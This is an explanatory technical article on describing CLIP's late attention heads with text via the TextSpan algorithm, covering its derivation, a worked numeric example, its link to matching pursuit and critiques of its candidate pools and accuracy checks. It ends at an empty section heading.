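# Describing CLIP's attention heads with text: how text bases are found, and how far heads specialize in colour, shape, count or place

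## What an attention head in CLIP contributes, and why text can describe it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. Training brings the two vectors close together when the text fits the image. Systems for classification, image search, segmentation and image generation build on CLIP, so researchers want to know what information its image vectors contain and which parts of the network contribute it.

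An attention head is a unit that gathers information from different regions of the image and adds it to the network's running result. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) isolated what each head adds and matched it with sentences using an algorithm called TextSpan. For some heads, nearly all the sentences concerned a single property, such as colour, shape, count or place. The method works because CLIP's image vector is a sum of separate contributions, and those contributions lie in the same space as the vectors for texts.

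### Two encoders and a joint space

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. To cover a broad range of visual concepts, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder each end in a linear projection that maps their output into the same vector space, called the joint space. This space has 512 dimensions in the smaller vision transformer models and 768 in ViT-L/14, which most work on heads uses.

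Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and compares every image with every text by cosine similarity. This is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it is high when they point in nearly the same direction. Training raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of the roughly one billion false pairings. Captions mention places, actions, styles and written words as well as objects, so an image vector matches its caption better if it records all of these. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP could recognize many locations and read some text in images, though it did poorly at counting objects in synthetic scenes.

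The joint space also makes it possible to classify images without any training on the classes in question, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog", encodes the sentences, and assigns the image to the class whose text vector lies closest to the image vector. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3% in accuracy by using the sentence instead of the bare class name, and a further 3.5% by averaging over 80 different sentence templates.

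### The image vector as a sum

The image encoders in this line of work are vision transformers, a design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. In ViT-L/14 the patches measure 14 by 14 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 256 of them. The network adds a learned code for the patch's position to each vector. It also places an extra vector, the class token, which corresponds to no region of the image, at the front of the sequence. The class token collects information from the patches as it passes through the network, and its final state becomes the output.

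The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, 24 in ViT-L/14. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both parts compute an update and add it to the vector already there. The final class token is therefore its initial value plus all the updates that it received, and because the projection $P$ into the joint space is linear, it applies to each update separately:

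$$\text{image vector} = P z^{0} + \sum_{l} P a^{l} + \sum_{l} P m^{l}$$

Here $z^{0}$ is the initial class token, $a^{l}$ is the update from the attention part of layer $l$, and $m^{l}$ is the update from its MLP. Each term is a direct contribution, a vector in the joint space from one component. An early layer also has indirect effects, because later layers take its updates as part of their input. These effects are included in the later layers' terms.

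### The output of a single head

The attention part of a layer divides further into heads that run in parallel. ViT-L/14 has 16 heads in each layer, and the attention update is the sum of their outputs. Each head computes its output at the class token in three steps.

1. The head assigns an attention weight to every position, meaning the 256 patches and the class token itself. The weights depend on the image and add up to 1.
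2. It multiplies the vector at each position by its value-output matrix, which training has fixed and which is the same for all images.
3. It adds up the results in proportion to the attention weights.

With the projection into the joint space included, the output of head $h$ in layer $l$ is

$$c^{l,h} = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i^{l,h}\, P\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the vector at position $i$ as it enters the layer, $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight on that position, $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ is the value-output matrix, and $N$ is the number of patches. "Head output" means this vector $c^{l,h}$ from here on. The usual label for a head gives its layer and its number, both counted from zero, so L22.H8 is head 8 in layer 22.

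According to *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026), the attention weights determine which positions supply information, for example a patch that shows an apple. The value-output matrix determines which information passes from there to the class token, for example the apple's redness. To specialize in colour, a head would need a matrix that passes on colour and little else, whatever object the weights picked out. The vectors inside ViT-L/14 have 1,024 dimensions, but each head's value-output matrix has rank 64, so a head can write into only a 64-dimensional part of that space. This makes it plausible that a modest number of directions could describe a head.

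Vision transformers also use layer normalization to rescale the vector before each attention part, each MLP and the final projection. For the inner layers, $z_i$ simply stands for the rescaled vector. For the last normalization, Gandelsman and colleagues record the mean and standard deviation for each image, absorb the scaling factor into $P$, and divide the remaining offset equally among the attention contributions.

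The derivation assumes a plain vision transformer. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) notes that the sum does not apply directly to designs that restrict attention to windows, grids or blocks of the image.

### Why the work concentrates on the last four layers

ViT-L/14 has 384 heads and 24 MLPs. To find out which of them matter for the output, Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation. They replaced a component's direct contribution with its average over the ImageNet validation images and measured zero-shot accuracy again. The average is the same for every image, so this removes the component's image-specific information but keeps its constant part. Deleting the whole contribution would also shift every image vector by that constant, and the shift would cause some of the loss in accuracy.

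The test covered three models from OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation of CLIP. Ablating all MLPs at once lowered the accuracy of ViT-L/14 only from 75.25% to 74.12%. The larger ViT-H/14 fell from 77.95% to 76.30%, and the smaller ViT-B/16 from 70.22% to 67.04%. Ablating the attention layers cumulatively, starting from the first, hardly changed accuracy until the last four layers, where it fell steeply. In a further test on ViT-L/14, ablating all MLPs together with everything the heads take from the class token's own position still left accuracy at 73.87%. So almost all the information that separates one ImageNet class from another comes from the image patches and enters the image vector directly through late attention heads.

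The result covers only direct contributions, because ablating an early layer in this way leaves its influence on later layers intact. An early layer may well detect that a patch is red, and a late head may then carry that information to the output. The result also relies on ImageNet accuracy, and ImageNet's classes are mostly kinds of object, so a component could convey something about lighting or the number of people in the picture without affecting the score. The approximation is looser for the smaller model, which lost more than three percentage points when its MLPs were ablated, compared with about one for ViT-L/14.

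Later studies kept the restriction to the last four layers. Gentile and colleagues examine those layers in ViT-L/14, and *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (Madasu, Lal and colleagues, 2024) examines them in six models of different size and origin. The four layers hold 64 heads in ViT-L/14, a sixth of the total. In a ViT-B, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, they hold 48, a third of the total.

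### The models and their training data

The name of a model gives its size and the width of its patches in pixels, so ViT-B/32 is the "Base" size with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Smaller patches mean more of them per image and a costlier model. The six models that Madasu and colleagues compared fall into three designs:

| Design | Patches per image | Layers × heads | Heads in the last four layers | Joint space | Training data of the two versions |
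|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 49 | 12 × 12 | 48 | 512 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs; DataComp |
| ViT-B/16 | 196 | 12 × 12 | 48 | 512 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs; LAION-2B |
| ViT-L/14 | 256 | 24 × 16 | 64 | 768 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs; LAION-2B |

OpenAI never published the 400 million image-text pairs it used to train CLIP. LAION-2B, a public alternative, is the English part of the collection introduced in *LAION-5B* (2022) and contains 2.32 billion of its 5.85 billion pairs. All the pairs had passed a filter based on an existing CLIP model. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained OpenCLIP models on LAION-2B with the same vision transformer designs as OpenAI's and largely the same recipe, apart from bigger batches. Their ViT-L/14 reached 75.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's.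 These two models therefore differ mainly in their training data, which makes them a good pair for studying how that data affects the heads.

The two ViT-B/32 models are harder to compare. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark for choosing training data, built around a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Participants select the data, while the training code and computing budget are fixed at each of four scales. At the largest scale, the organizers' own selection of 1.4 billion pairs, DataComp-1B, produced a ViT-L/14 with 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet. The two smallest scales train a ViT-B/32 on 12.8 million or 128 million samples. Madasu and colleagues do not state which scale their DataComp model comes from. A follow-up study, *Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025), reports that a ViT-B/32 labelled DataComp correctly classifies 41.66% of the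 images in Food-101, a set of food photographs, compared with 84.01% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32. A gap that large suggests that the DataComp model came from one of the two smallest scales. If so, any difference between the two models' heads may be due more to the DataComp model's limited training than to the data it was trained on.

### From head outputs to sentences

Zero-shot classification ranks sentences by their inner product with the image vector, once the text vectors have equal length. The image vector is the sum of contributions from all heads, all MLPs and the initial class token, so this inner product is the sum of each contribution's inner product with the sentence's vector. One can therefore compute how much a given head adds to the total for any image and any sentence, such as "A photo of a dog", "An image with a red color" or "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea".

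A head's output can be compared with sentences, but the result may not be easy to interpret. CLIP's training compared only complete image vectors with captions, so nothing required a single head's output to point in the direction of any sentence. Image and text vectors also tend to occupy separate regions of the joint space, a "modality gap" that Gentile and colleagues correct for before comparing the two. Because of such offsets, a head's output may have a high inner product with some sentence for every image, which does not show what the head distinguishes. The informative part of the output is how it changes from one image to the next, which is also the part that mean-ablation removes. Describing a head with text therefore means finding sentences that describe this variation.

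## Selecting the sentences that describe one head

TextSpan takes one head's outputs for many images and a pool of candidate sentences. It returns a short, ordered list of the sentences that account for as much of the variation in those outputs as possible. Gandelsman and colleagues compare the result to the head's principal components, except that each direction has a matching text.

### The objective

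Let $c_1, \dots, c_K$ be the outputs of one head for $K$ images, and let $c_{\text{avg}}$ be their average. A set of sentences $\mathcal{T}$ spans a subspace, consisting of every vector that one can build by adding up multiples of their text vectors. The projection $\text{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c)$ is the point in this subspace that lies closest to $c$. Gandelsman and colleagues define the variance that $\mathcal{T}$ explains as

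$$V_{\text{explained}}(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\| \text{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - c_{\text{avg}}) \right\|^2$$

Subtracting $c_{\text{avg}}$ centres the outputs, which leaves only their variation between images. Without the projection, the same formula gives the head's total variance. Dividing the projected variance by this total gives the share that the sentences explain, and the task is to choose the $m$ sentences from the pool that maximize this share.

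Each centred output splits into a part inside the subspace and a part at right angles to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. The set that explains the most variance therefore also leaves the smallest squared error. This makes the task a case of generalized column subset selection, which Farahat and Ghodsi (2013) define in *A Fast Greedy Algorithm for Generalized Column Subset Selection* as picking a few columns from a source matrix that best approximate the span of a target matrix. For a CLIP head, the text vectors are the source columns and the centred head outputs are the target columns.

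### Why the search is greedy

If any direction were allowed, principal component analysis (PCA) would solve the problem exactly. It uses one standard matrix calculation to find the direction along which the outputs vary most, then the best direction at right angles to the first, and so on. No such formula exists when the directions must come from a list of sentences. Trying every combination is also impractical, because the main pool in this work has 3,498 sentences, which form more than four quadrillion sets of five.

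*Greedy Column Subset Selection* (2016) proves that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm that picks only $k$ columns can guarantee more than about 63% of what the best $k$ columns would achieve. P = NP would mean that a large class of seemingly intractable problems had fast solutions. The 63% limit applies to the worst case, and an ordinary pool of sentences may be much easier.

TextSpan therefore picks one sentence at a time, without revising earlier choices. Five rounds over the main pool require computing 17,490 scores. The resulting list may not be the best one, because the best pair of sentences need not include the best single sentence. For example, a sentence whose direction lies between two others can explain more than either of them alone, but those two together may explain more than it does when paired with either.

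The same paper also proves that its own greedy algorithm reaches a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of what the best $k$ columns explain if it selects $16k / (\varepsilon\, \sigma_{\min})$ columns. Here $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the best set, and it is close to zero when some of the set's columns are nearly redundant. *Generalized Leverage Scores* (2022) objects that $\sigma_{\min}$ is unknown in advance and could be arbitrarily small. Even in a favourable case, where the best five columns are unit vectors at right angles and $\sigma_{\min}$ equals 1, the formula gives 800 columns to reach 90% of what those five explain. Greedy selection usually does far better in practice, as *Greedy Column Subset Selection* notes, but the theorem offers little assurance about a list of five sentences. It also does not cover TextSpan, which scores its candidates differently.

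### The algorithm step by step

TextSpan needs the head outputs, the candidate sentences and the desired number of sentences $m$. It then proceeds as follows.

1. Stack the head's outputs for the $K$ images as the rows of a matrix $C$.
2. Encode the $M$ candidate sentences, project each text vector onto the span of the head outputs, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix $R$.
3. Compute $D = RC^{T}$, which holds the dot product of every text with every output. For each text, calculate the variance of its dot products across the images. This variance is the text's score.
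4. Add the text with the highest score to the list. Call its current vector $r$.
5. Remove the direction $r$ from every output, replacing $c$ with $c - \frac{\langle c, r\rangle}{\|r\|^2}\, r$. Add the removed part to a running reconstruction of the outputs.
6. Remove the same direction from every text vector in the same way.
7. Return to step 3 until the list has $m$ sentences.

The projection in step 2 removes the part of a sentence's vector that lies outside the space of the head's outputs. In ViT-L/14, that space spans only 64 of the 768 dimensions, apart from small offsets, so the projection removes most of the vector. A randomly oriented vector would keep about a twelfth of its squared length.

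Step 6 reduces the chosen text's vector to zero, so TextSpan cannot choose it twice. A close paraphrase of that text is left with only a short vector and will rarely score well in later rounds. The step also makes each new direction perpendicular to all earlier ones, so the variance removed in each round can be added up without double counting.

Steps 3 and 5 treat the length of a text vector differently. The removal divides by $\|r\|^2$, so only the direction of $r$ affects the result. The score is not divided this way, so doubling the length of a text vector quadruples its score without changing the variance that its direction explains.

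### A worked example

An invented example with two-dimensional outputs shows the consequences. Suppose that a head's centred outputs for four images are $(3,1)$, $(-3,-1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Their squared lengths are 10, 10, 2 and 2, so the total variance is $24/4 = 6$. The pool holds three texts, A, B and C, whose vectors all have length 1. A can be read as "red", C as "blue" and B as "purple", a mixture of the other two.

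| Text | Vector | Score in round one | Remainder after round one | Score in round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ("red") | (1, 0) | 5 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| B ("purple") | (0.8, 0.6) | 4.52 | (0, 0.6) | 0.36 |
| C ("blue") | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |

In round one, the dot products of A with the four outputs are 3, −3, 1 and −1, and their variance is $(9+9+1+1)/4 = 5$. For B they are 3, −3, 0.2 and −0.2, with a variance of 4.52, and for C the variance is 1. TextSpan chooses A, which explains 5/6 (83%) of the total variance. The best single direction is roughly $(0.97, 0.23)$, tilted slightly from A towards C, and explains 87%. TextSpan cannot choose it because no text in the pool points that way.

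TextSpan then removes the horizontal direction from every vector. The outputs become $(0,1)$, $(0,-1)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(0,1)$, with a remaining variance of 1. B shrinks to $(0, 0.6)$, while C has no horizontal part and stays the same. B and C now lie on the same line, so either would explain all the remaining variance. But C scores 1 and B scores $0.6^2 \times 1 = 0.36$, so TextSpan picks C only because its remainder is longer. If the scores were divided by squared length, both would be 1, and the choice between "purple" and "blue" would depend on which came first in the file.

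The original length of a text vector matters in the same way. If the encoder had given "blue" the vector $(0, 0.5)$, its score in round two would have been 0.25, and "purple" would have been chosen instead. The subspace and the explained variance would have stayed the same, but the second label would have been different.

### Length matters in round one as well

In the example, all three texts lie in the plane of the outputs. A real sentence has most of its vector outside the head's space, and the projection in step 2 shortens different sentences by different amounts before the first choice. Suppose that the joint space has a third dimension, which the head never uses, and add a text D with the vector $(0.5, 0.1, 0.86)$, whose length is also about 1. The projection leaves $(0.5, 0.1)$, which points almost exactly along the best direction and would explain 87% of the variance, more than A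 does. But D scores only 1.36, far below A, because the projection has shortened it.

The missing division is a defect if the only aim is to cover the outputs with few directions, but it has some merit for naming those directions. Three quarters of D's squared length lies in the dimension that the head never uses, so D mainly describes something else and would be a poor label for the head, even though its projected direction fits. Without the division, TextSpan favours sentences with a large part of their vector in the space still to be explained. It therefore gives up some explained variance for labels that are more likely to fit, though its stated objective does not include this preference.

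### What a later label names

Only the first label represents a sentence's whole projected vector. From the second round on, TextSpan removes the directions of the earlier choices from each sentence's vector and works with what remains, but it still prints the full sentence as the label. If "blue" were missing from the example's pool, "purple" would come second, and the direction under that label would be $(0, 1)$, the part of purple that is not red. A reader who took the label literally would conclude that the head responds to purple itself rather than to that part of it.

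The same caution applies to real lists. For head L21.H9 in ViT-L/14, Gandelsman and colleagues report "Photograph with a blue color palette" first and "Image with a purple color" second. The second direction therefore represents whatever distinguishes purple from blue in this head's output. That may be something like redness, but we can't tell from the label alone. It is still reasonable to say that this head deals with colour, because both sentences concern colour and the difference between them plausibly does too.

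Mixed lists are harder to interpret. The first three labels of L21.H4 are "An image with dogs", "A picture of a bridge" and "A photo with the letter R". By the third round, TextSpan has removed two directions from the embedding of the sentence about the letter, and what remains may have little to do with letters. The list is therefore not evidence that L21.H4 detects dogs, bridges and the letter R separately.

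Gandelsman and colleagues check a label by retrieving the images whose head outputs have the largest dot product with the label's text vector and looking at whether those images match the description. The formula for this check uses the sentence's complete text vector, not the remainder that TextSpan selected. A good match therefore shows that the head's output varies with what the sentence describes, but it does not show what the remainder adds to the labels before it.

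The score also doesn't depend on sign. In the example, the output $(-3,-1)$ contributes as much to A's variance as $(3,1)$ does, although it points away from "red". Each label names only one end of a direction, so when Gandelsman and colleagues draw heatmaps for individual images, they show both the description with the largest coefficient and the one with the smallest, which is often negative.

### Centring and the rank of the text projection

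The objective uses centred outputs, but the published pseudocode has no centring step. Given the same projected texts, TextSpan selects the same sentences with or without centring, because shifting all the values by the same amount doesn't change their variance, and the removal in step 5 acts on the average output as it does on each single output. However, the span of the uncentred outputs can include one additional dimension, the direction of their average, which slightly changes the projected texts. The reconstruction in step 5 also keeps only the parts of the average output that lie along the chosen directions, while an implementation that centres first can add the whole average back at the end.

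The descriptions of step 2 also differ. Gandelsman and colleagues write that they project the texts onto the span of the outputs, which would keep every dimension in which the outputs vary. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) describes this step as a projection onto the first principal components, which would drop the dimensions in which the outputs vary only slightly. The pseudocode does not take the number of components as an input.

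Projecting the texts onto the full span of the head's outputs does not change the first-round scores, because the discarded part of each text is perpendicular to every output. The projection affects only which direction TextSpan then removes. Keeping fewer components changes the scores from the start, though only slightly for sentences whose score comes mainly from high-variance directions. It also limits the length of the list, because nothing remains of any text once TextSpan has chosen as many sentences as there are components. Anyone who wants to reproduce the published lists exactly should take both settings from the code that Gandelsman and colleagues link on their project page.

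### Comparison with principal component analysis

Both methods work from the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the head outputs, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. In the example,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The variance of the dot products with any vector $v$ equals $v^{T}\Sigma v$. PCA maximizes this variance over all vectors of length 1, while TextSpan maximizes it over the current text vectors, whatever their length. TextSpan can therefore never explain more variance than PCA with the same number of directions. In the example, TextSpan explains 83% of the variance with one direction and PCA explains 87%. Both explain all of it with two.

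Each TextSpan direction is labelled with a text description, whereas a principal component is only a list of numbers that someone still has to interpret, for instance by searching for texts that point in a similar direction. An advantage of principal components is that they don't depend on a pool of sentences. The head's outputs determine them completely, except for their sign, as long as no two components explain equal amounts of variance.

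PCA also indicates how much of a head's variance a short list can cover. Basile and colleagues ran 80,000 ImageNet images through several vision transformers, including OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP, and calculated the principal components of every head's output. In the late layers, the first component explained about 10% of a head's variance on average, far below the 87% in the example. No later component can explain more than the first, so any five directions cover at most about half of the variance in such a head. A published list of five sentences is therefore the start of a longer basis and usually leaves most of the head's variance unexplained.

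Basile and colleagues tested whether TextSpan only describes a head's first principal component. For each head in the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, they selected five sentences to fit that component alone and compared them with TextSpan's five. The two lists were very similar for some heads, such as L22.H8, whose sentences concern letters. For other heads the lists differed substantially, so the sentences fitted to the first component would have given an incomplete picture.

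### TextSpan as a form of matching pursuit

Approximating a signal with a few elements from a fixed collection, or dictionary, is an old task in signal processing called sparse approximation. *Interlacing Polynomial Method for Matrix Approximation via Generalized Column and Row Selection* (2023) lists it among the special cases of generalized column subset selection. Matching pursuit is a standard family of greedy methods for this task. Orthogonal Matching Pursuit approximates a single vector, while Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (SOMP) approximates many vectors with the same few dictionary elements, as is needed for a head's outputs across many images.

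In each round, SOMP compares every dictionary element with the residuals, the parts of the signals that its earlier choices don't explain. It adds the element with the highest score and refits all the chosen elements to the original signals by least squares. Unlike TextSpan, it never changes the dictionary. Basile and colleagues prove by induction that the two procedures still choose the same elements and leave the same residuals if they start from the same dictionary and use the same score.

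The proof uses the fact that the residuals are perpendicular to everything chosen so far. The part of a text vector that lies in the already covered space therefore adds nothing to its dot product with a residual, so the complete vector and its remainder get the same score. In round two of the example, the complete vector for "purple", $(0.8, 0.6)$, and its remainder, $(0, 0.6)$, both have a dot product of 0.6 with the residual $(0,1)$. Removing directions from the texts in step 6 thus doesn't change the scores in the next round. It gives step 5 a perpendicular direction, so that a single subtraction replaces a new least-squares fit.

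TextSpan's selection rule is more naturally read as comparing each complete sentence with the variation it has yet to explain. In round two, TextSpan picks "blue" over "purple" because most of the vector for "purple" points towards red, which the first label already covers. TextSpan therefore shares SOMP's preference for long remainders.

TextSpan still differs from SOMP in two ways, both of which Basile and colleagues regard as light modifications. It first filters the dictionary by projecting the texts into the head's space, and it scores texts by variance, while SOMP adds up the absolute values of the dot products. The choice of score can matter for rare properties. Suppose one text has a dot product of 10 with one image in a hundred and 0 with the others, and a second text has 0.5 with half the images and −0.5 with the other half. The first text has the higher variance, 0.99 against 0.25,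 but the second has the higher average absolute value, 0.5 against 0.1. Variance favours sentences that have large dot products with a few images, so a label may be chosen because of a small part of the image collection.

The link to matching pursuit also makes the approach easier to apply to other networks. Maiorca's doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), includes a method called Head Pursuit, which uses SOMP to find specialized attention heads in models that generate text.

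### Why the labels are not unique

In the worked example, any two of "red", "blue" and "purple" span the whole plane and explain 100% of the variance, so the objective does not favour any of the three pairs. TextSpan selects "red" and "blue" because of its greedy order and the lengths of the vectors.

With more dimensions, the number of equally good lists grows. If a head's outputs vary in 64 dimensions, any 64 sentences explain all of the variance, whatever they are about, as long as their projected vectors are linearly independent. High explained variance from a long list is therefore weak evidence that the individual labels are right. The labels at the top of the list are more informative, because TextSpan chose each of them from the whole pool while most of the variance was still unexplained. Even there, the second-best candidate may have scored only slightly lower, as "purple" did with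 4.52 against 5, and the printed list does not show the difference. Adding or rewording a few candidates can change which sentence is chosen in one round and, because TextSpan removes the chosen sentence's direction, which sentences are chosen in all later rounds.

The subspace that the sentences span is more stable than the sentences themselves. Whether the property they share is as stable as the subspace depends on the pool. In the example, all three pairs consist of colours, so choosing a different pair would not change the conclusion that the head deals with colour. But if the pool also contained "sunset", and its projected vector lay in the same plane, "red" and "sunset" would span that plane just as well.

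A list that keeps to one property is informative because TextSpan's score doesn't favour sentences that resemble earlier ones. If anything, it puts them at a disadvantage, since each choice shortens the remainders of similar texts. When TextSpan returns five colours in a row, each of the later four scored highest on the variation that the earlier colours left unexplained. By contrast, COMP, the selection rule from Gentile and colleagues, gives candidates extra credit for being close to the texts already chosen.

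## Choosing the candidate sentences and the size of the basis

TextSpan can only return sentences from its candidate pool, so the pool limits which properties can appear in a head's list. The user also chooses the basis size $m$, the number of sentences selected per head. Gandelsman and colleagues compared four pools and six basis sizes by measuring how well CLIP classifies ImageNet images using only the selected directions.

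### Four pools

| Pool | Entries | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General descriptions | 3,498 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), asked for characteristics that could apply to many kinds of image |
| Common words | 3,498 | The most frequent English words in Google's Trillion Word Corpus |
| Random vectors | 3,498 | Random draws from a Gaussian distribution, with no text attached |
| Class-specific descriptions | 28,767 | ChatGPT, asked for 40 characteristics of each ImageNet class |

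The published labels come from the general pool, which ChatGPT generated from a prompt for short, generic phrases that each describe one characteristic and together cover as many categories as possible. At least two of the prompt's six example phrases became labels word for word: "Wildlife in their natural habitat" for L21.H15 and "An image with cold green tones" for L22.H10.

ChatGPT generated the class-specific pool from a prompt for characteristics that hold for almost all images of a class, with an instruction not to mention the class name. The prompt's examples covered texture, place, artistic style, number of objects, colour palette, viewpoint and season. Forty phrases for each of 1,000 classes would make 40,000, so ChatGPT must have repeated phrases often or returned fewer than 40 for some classes.

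### The extension by hand

Gandelsman and colleagues used more than one prompt to build the general pool. After seeing an initial result, they asked ChatGPT for more sentences of the types they had noticed in it, such as colours and letters. It is unclear from their description whether they noticed these types in ChatGPT's list or in the sentences that TextSpan had selected for the heads. The latter would be more of a concern, because they would have tuned the pool to the heads it was meant to describe.

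Extending the pool with more sentences about properties noticed early on affects how uniform a head's list can look. The top five labels of L22.H8 all have the form "A photo with the letter V", each with a different letter. If the pool had contained only one sentence about letters, TextSpan would have filled the other four places with sentences about other things, and the same head would have looked mixed. The extra sentences can't make a head look specialized in letters by themselves, since each one still has to score higher than every other candidate to be chosen. But a property that nobody noticed early on got no extra sentences, so a head that specializes in it may look incoherent for that reason alone.

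Giving a property more sentences also makes it more likely that a head's labels will share that property by chance, but chance is still a poor explanation for the lists. If a fifth of the pool concerned places and TextSpan picked at random, all five labels would concern places in about one head out of 3,125 ($0.2^5$), and ViT-L/14 has only 64 heads in its last four layers. The number of heads per property is less reliable. A model may appear to have more colour heads than shape heads partly because the pool contains more colour sentences. Running TextSpan on the pool from before the extension would help settle this, but the published comparison does not include it.

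### The accuracy check

To test whether the bases preserve what CLIP needs for classification, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the output of each of the 64 late heads in ViT-L/14 with its projection onto that head's text basis. They mean-ablated all MLPs and all earlier attention layers, and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet with 10 to 60 sentences per head, in steps of 10. With 60 sentences from the general pool, accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the full model.

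The text bases account for only part of this loss of 2.48 percentage points. Mean-ablating the MLPs alone lowers accuracy by 1.13 points. If the effects add up, the remaining 1.35 points come from the ablated early attention layers and the projection. A cleaner baseline would be the accuracy with the same components ablated and the late heads left intact.

At every basis size, the general descriptions gave higher accuracy than the common words or the random vectors. The class-specific descriptions did better than the general ones when each head had few sentences, but at 60 sentences the two pools gave similar results.

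### Why 60 directions are not a strict test

Gandelsman and colleagues conclude that a 60-dimensional subspace described by text can approximate each head's 768-dimensional output. The compression is slight, because each value-output matrix has rank 64, so any 60 independent directions leave only about four of the head's own dimensions uncovered. Across the 64 late heads, the bases contain 3,840 directions, compared with the 4,096 singular vectors that Gentile and colleagues count in the heads' value-output matrices.

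The choice of directions matters little at this size. A randomly oriented subspace with $m$ of the 64 dimensions contains, on average, $m/64$ of a head's variance, however unevenly that variance is spread over the dimensions.

| Directions per head | Average share of variance in a random subspace |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 20 | 31% |
| 30 | 47% |
| 40 | 63% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 60 | 94% |

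These figures apply to directions within the head's own space, into which TextSpan projects the candidates. Sixty random directions in the full joint space would account for only about 8% of the variance.

With 60 directions, even a random subspace preserves nearly all of the accuracy, so good accuracy is weak evidence that the pool of candidate sentences was well chosen. This is probably why the class-specific and general pools reach similar accuracy at that size.

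With only 10 directions, a random subspace misses 84% of the variance, so the choice of directions in the pool matters a great deal. The random pool in the experiment is a harder baseline to beat than the table suggests, because TextSpan picks the best of the pool's 3,498 vectors in each round. In 64 dimensions, the best of that many random vectors typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.45 with any given direction, so it captures about a fifth of the variance along that direction, compared with 1/64 for an average random vector. The general descriptions still preserved more accuracy than this baseline, which is evidence that the directions of image descriptions fit the heads' outputs better than arbitrary ones.

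Part of this advantage may come from how the check measures success. Zero-shot classification uses only the parts of the image vector that lie along the text vectors of the class names. Any pool that has passed through the same text encoder may preserve these parts better than random vectors do, even if its sentences describe the heads poorly. The shared encoder can't be the whole explanation, because the general descriptions did better than the common words, which also went through it. But the two pools differ in form as well as content. The common words include "the" and "of", which describe nothing visible, and the list has no phrases like "an image of", which resemble the templates used for class names. Putting each common word into such a template would make the comparison fairer.

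The class-specific pool's advantage at small basis sizes is also hard to interpret. The pool has about eight times as many candidates, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a direction that fits well. In addition, ChatGPT wrote the pool's sentences for the same 1,000 classes that the accuracy check uses. A random sample of 3,498 class-specific sentences would remove the size difference, and a test on images from other classes would show whether any remaining advantage extends to them.

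With small bases, the projection may also discard much of a head's average output. Anyone repeating the check can avoid this by centring the outputs first and adding the whole average back afterwards. At 60 directions this hardly matters, because little lies outside the basis.

### Accuracy does not test the labels

The projection depends only on the subspace that the chosen directions span, so shuffling or deleting the labels in a head's list would not change the accuracy. The random vectors, for example, have no labels but still have an accuracy score at every basis size.

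ImageNet accuracy is also a narrow measure of what the subspace preserves, since most of the classes are kinds of object. And because the check replaces all 64 heads at once, a badly described head can go unnoticed if the others carry enough information to identify the class.

Looking at images is a more direct way to judge the labels. Gandelsman and colleagues picked three late heads at random and, for each head's top ten descriptions, retrieved the three ImageNet validation images whose head outputs matched the description best. They report that the images fitted the description in most cases, but they judged this by eye and give no score. Gentile and colleagues had a language model that can process images rate how well retrieved images matched their descriptions. They concluded that TextSpan's lists were too coarse to capture a head's full function, with both the original pool and a far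 larger one. A larger pool may offer better candidates, but TextSpan still describes a whole head with one short list.

### Choosing the basis size

The choice of $m$ hardly matters for naming a head. TextSpan never revises an earlier choice, so the first five sentences are the same whether it stops at five or continues to 60. The published top-five lists are the first five sentences of 60-sentence bases.

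The size of the basis matters if the basis has to replace the head's output. Reconstructing the image vector takes a long list of sentences, although each later label refers only to the part of its sentence that the earlier ones don't cover. To decide how many of the labels to interpret, one can run TextSpan on an equally large pool of random vectors and compare the explained variance after each round. Once a new sentence adds no more explained variance than the next random vector would, that variance doesn't support its label.

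### Coverage and wording of the pool

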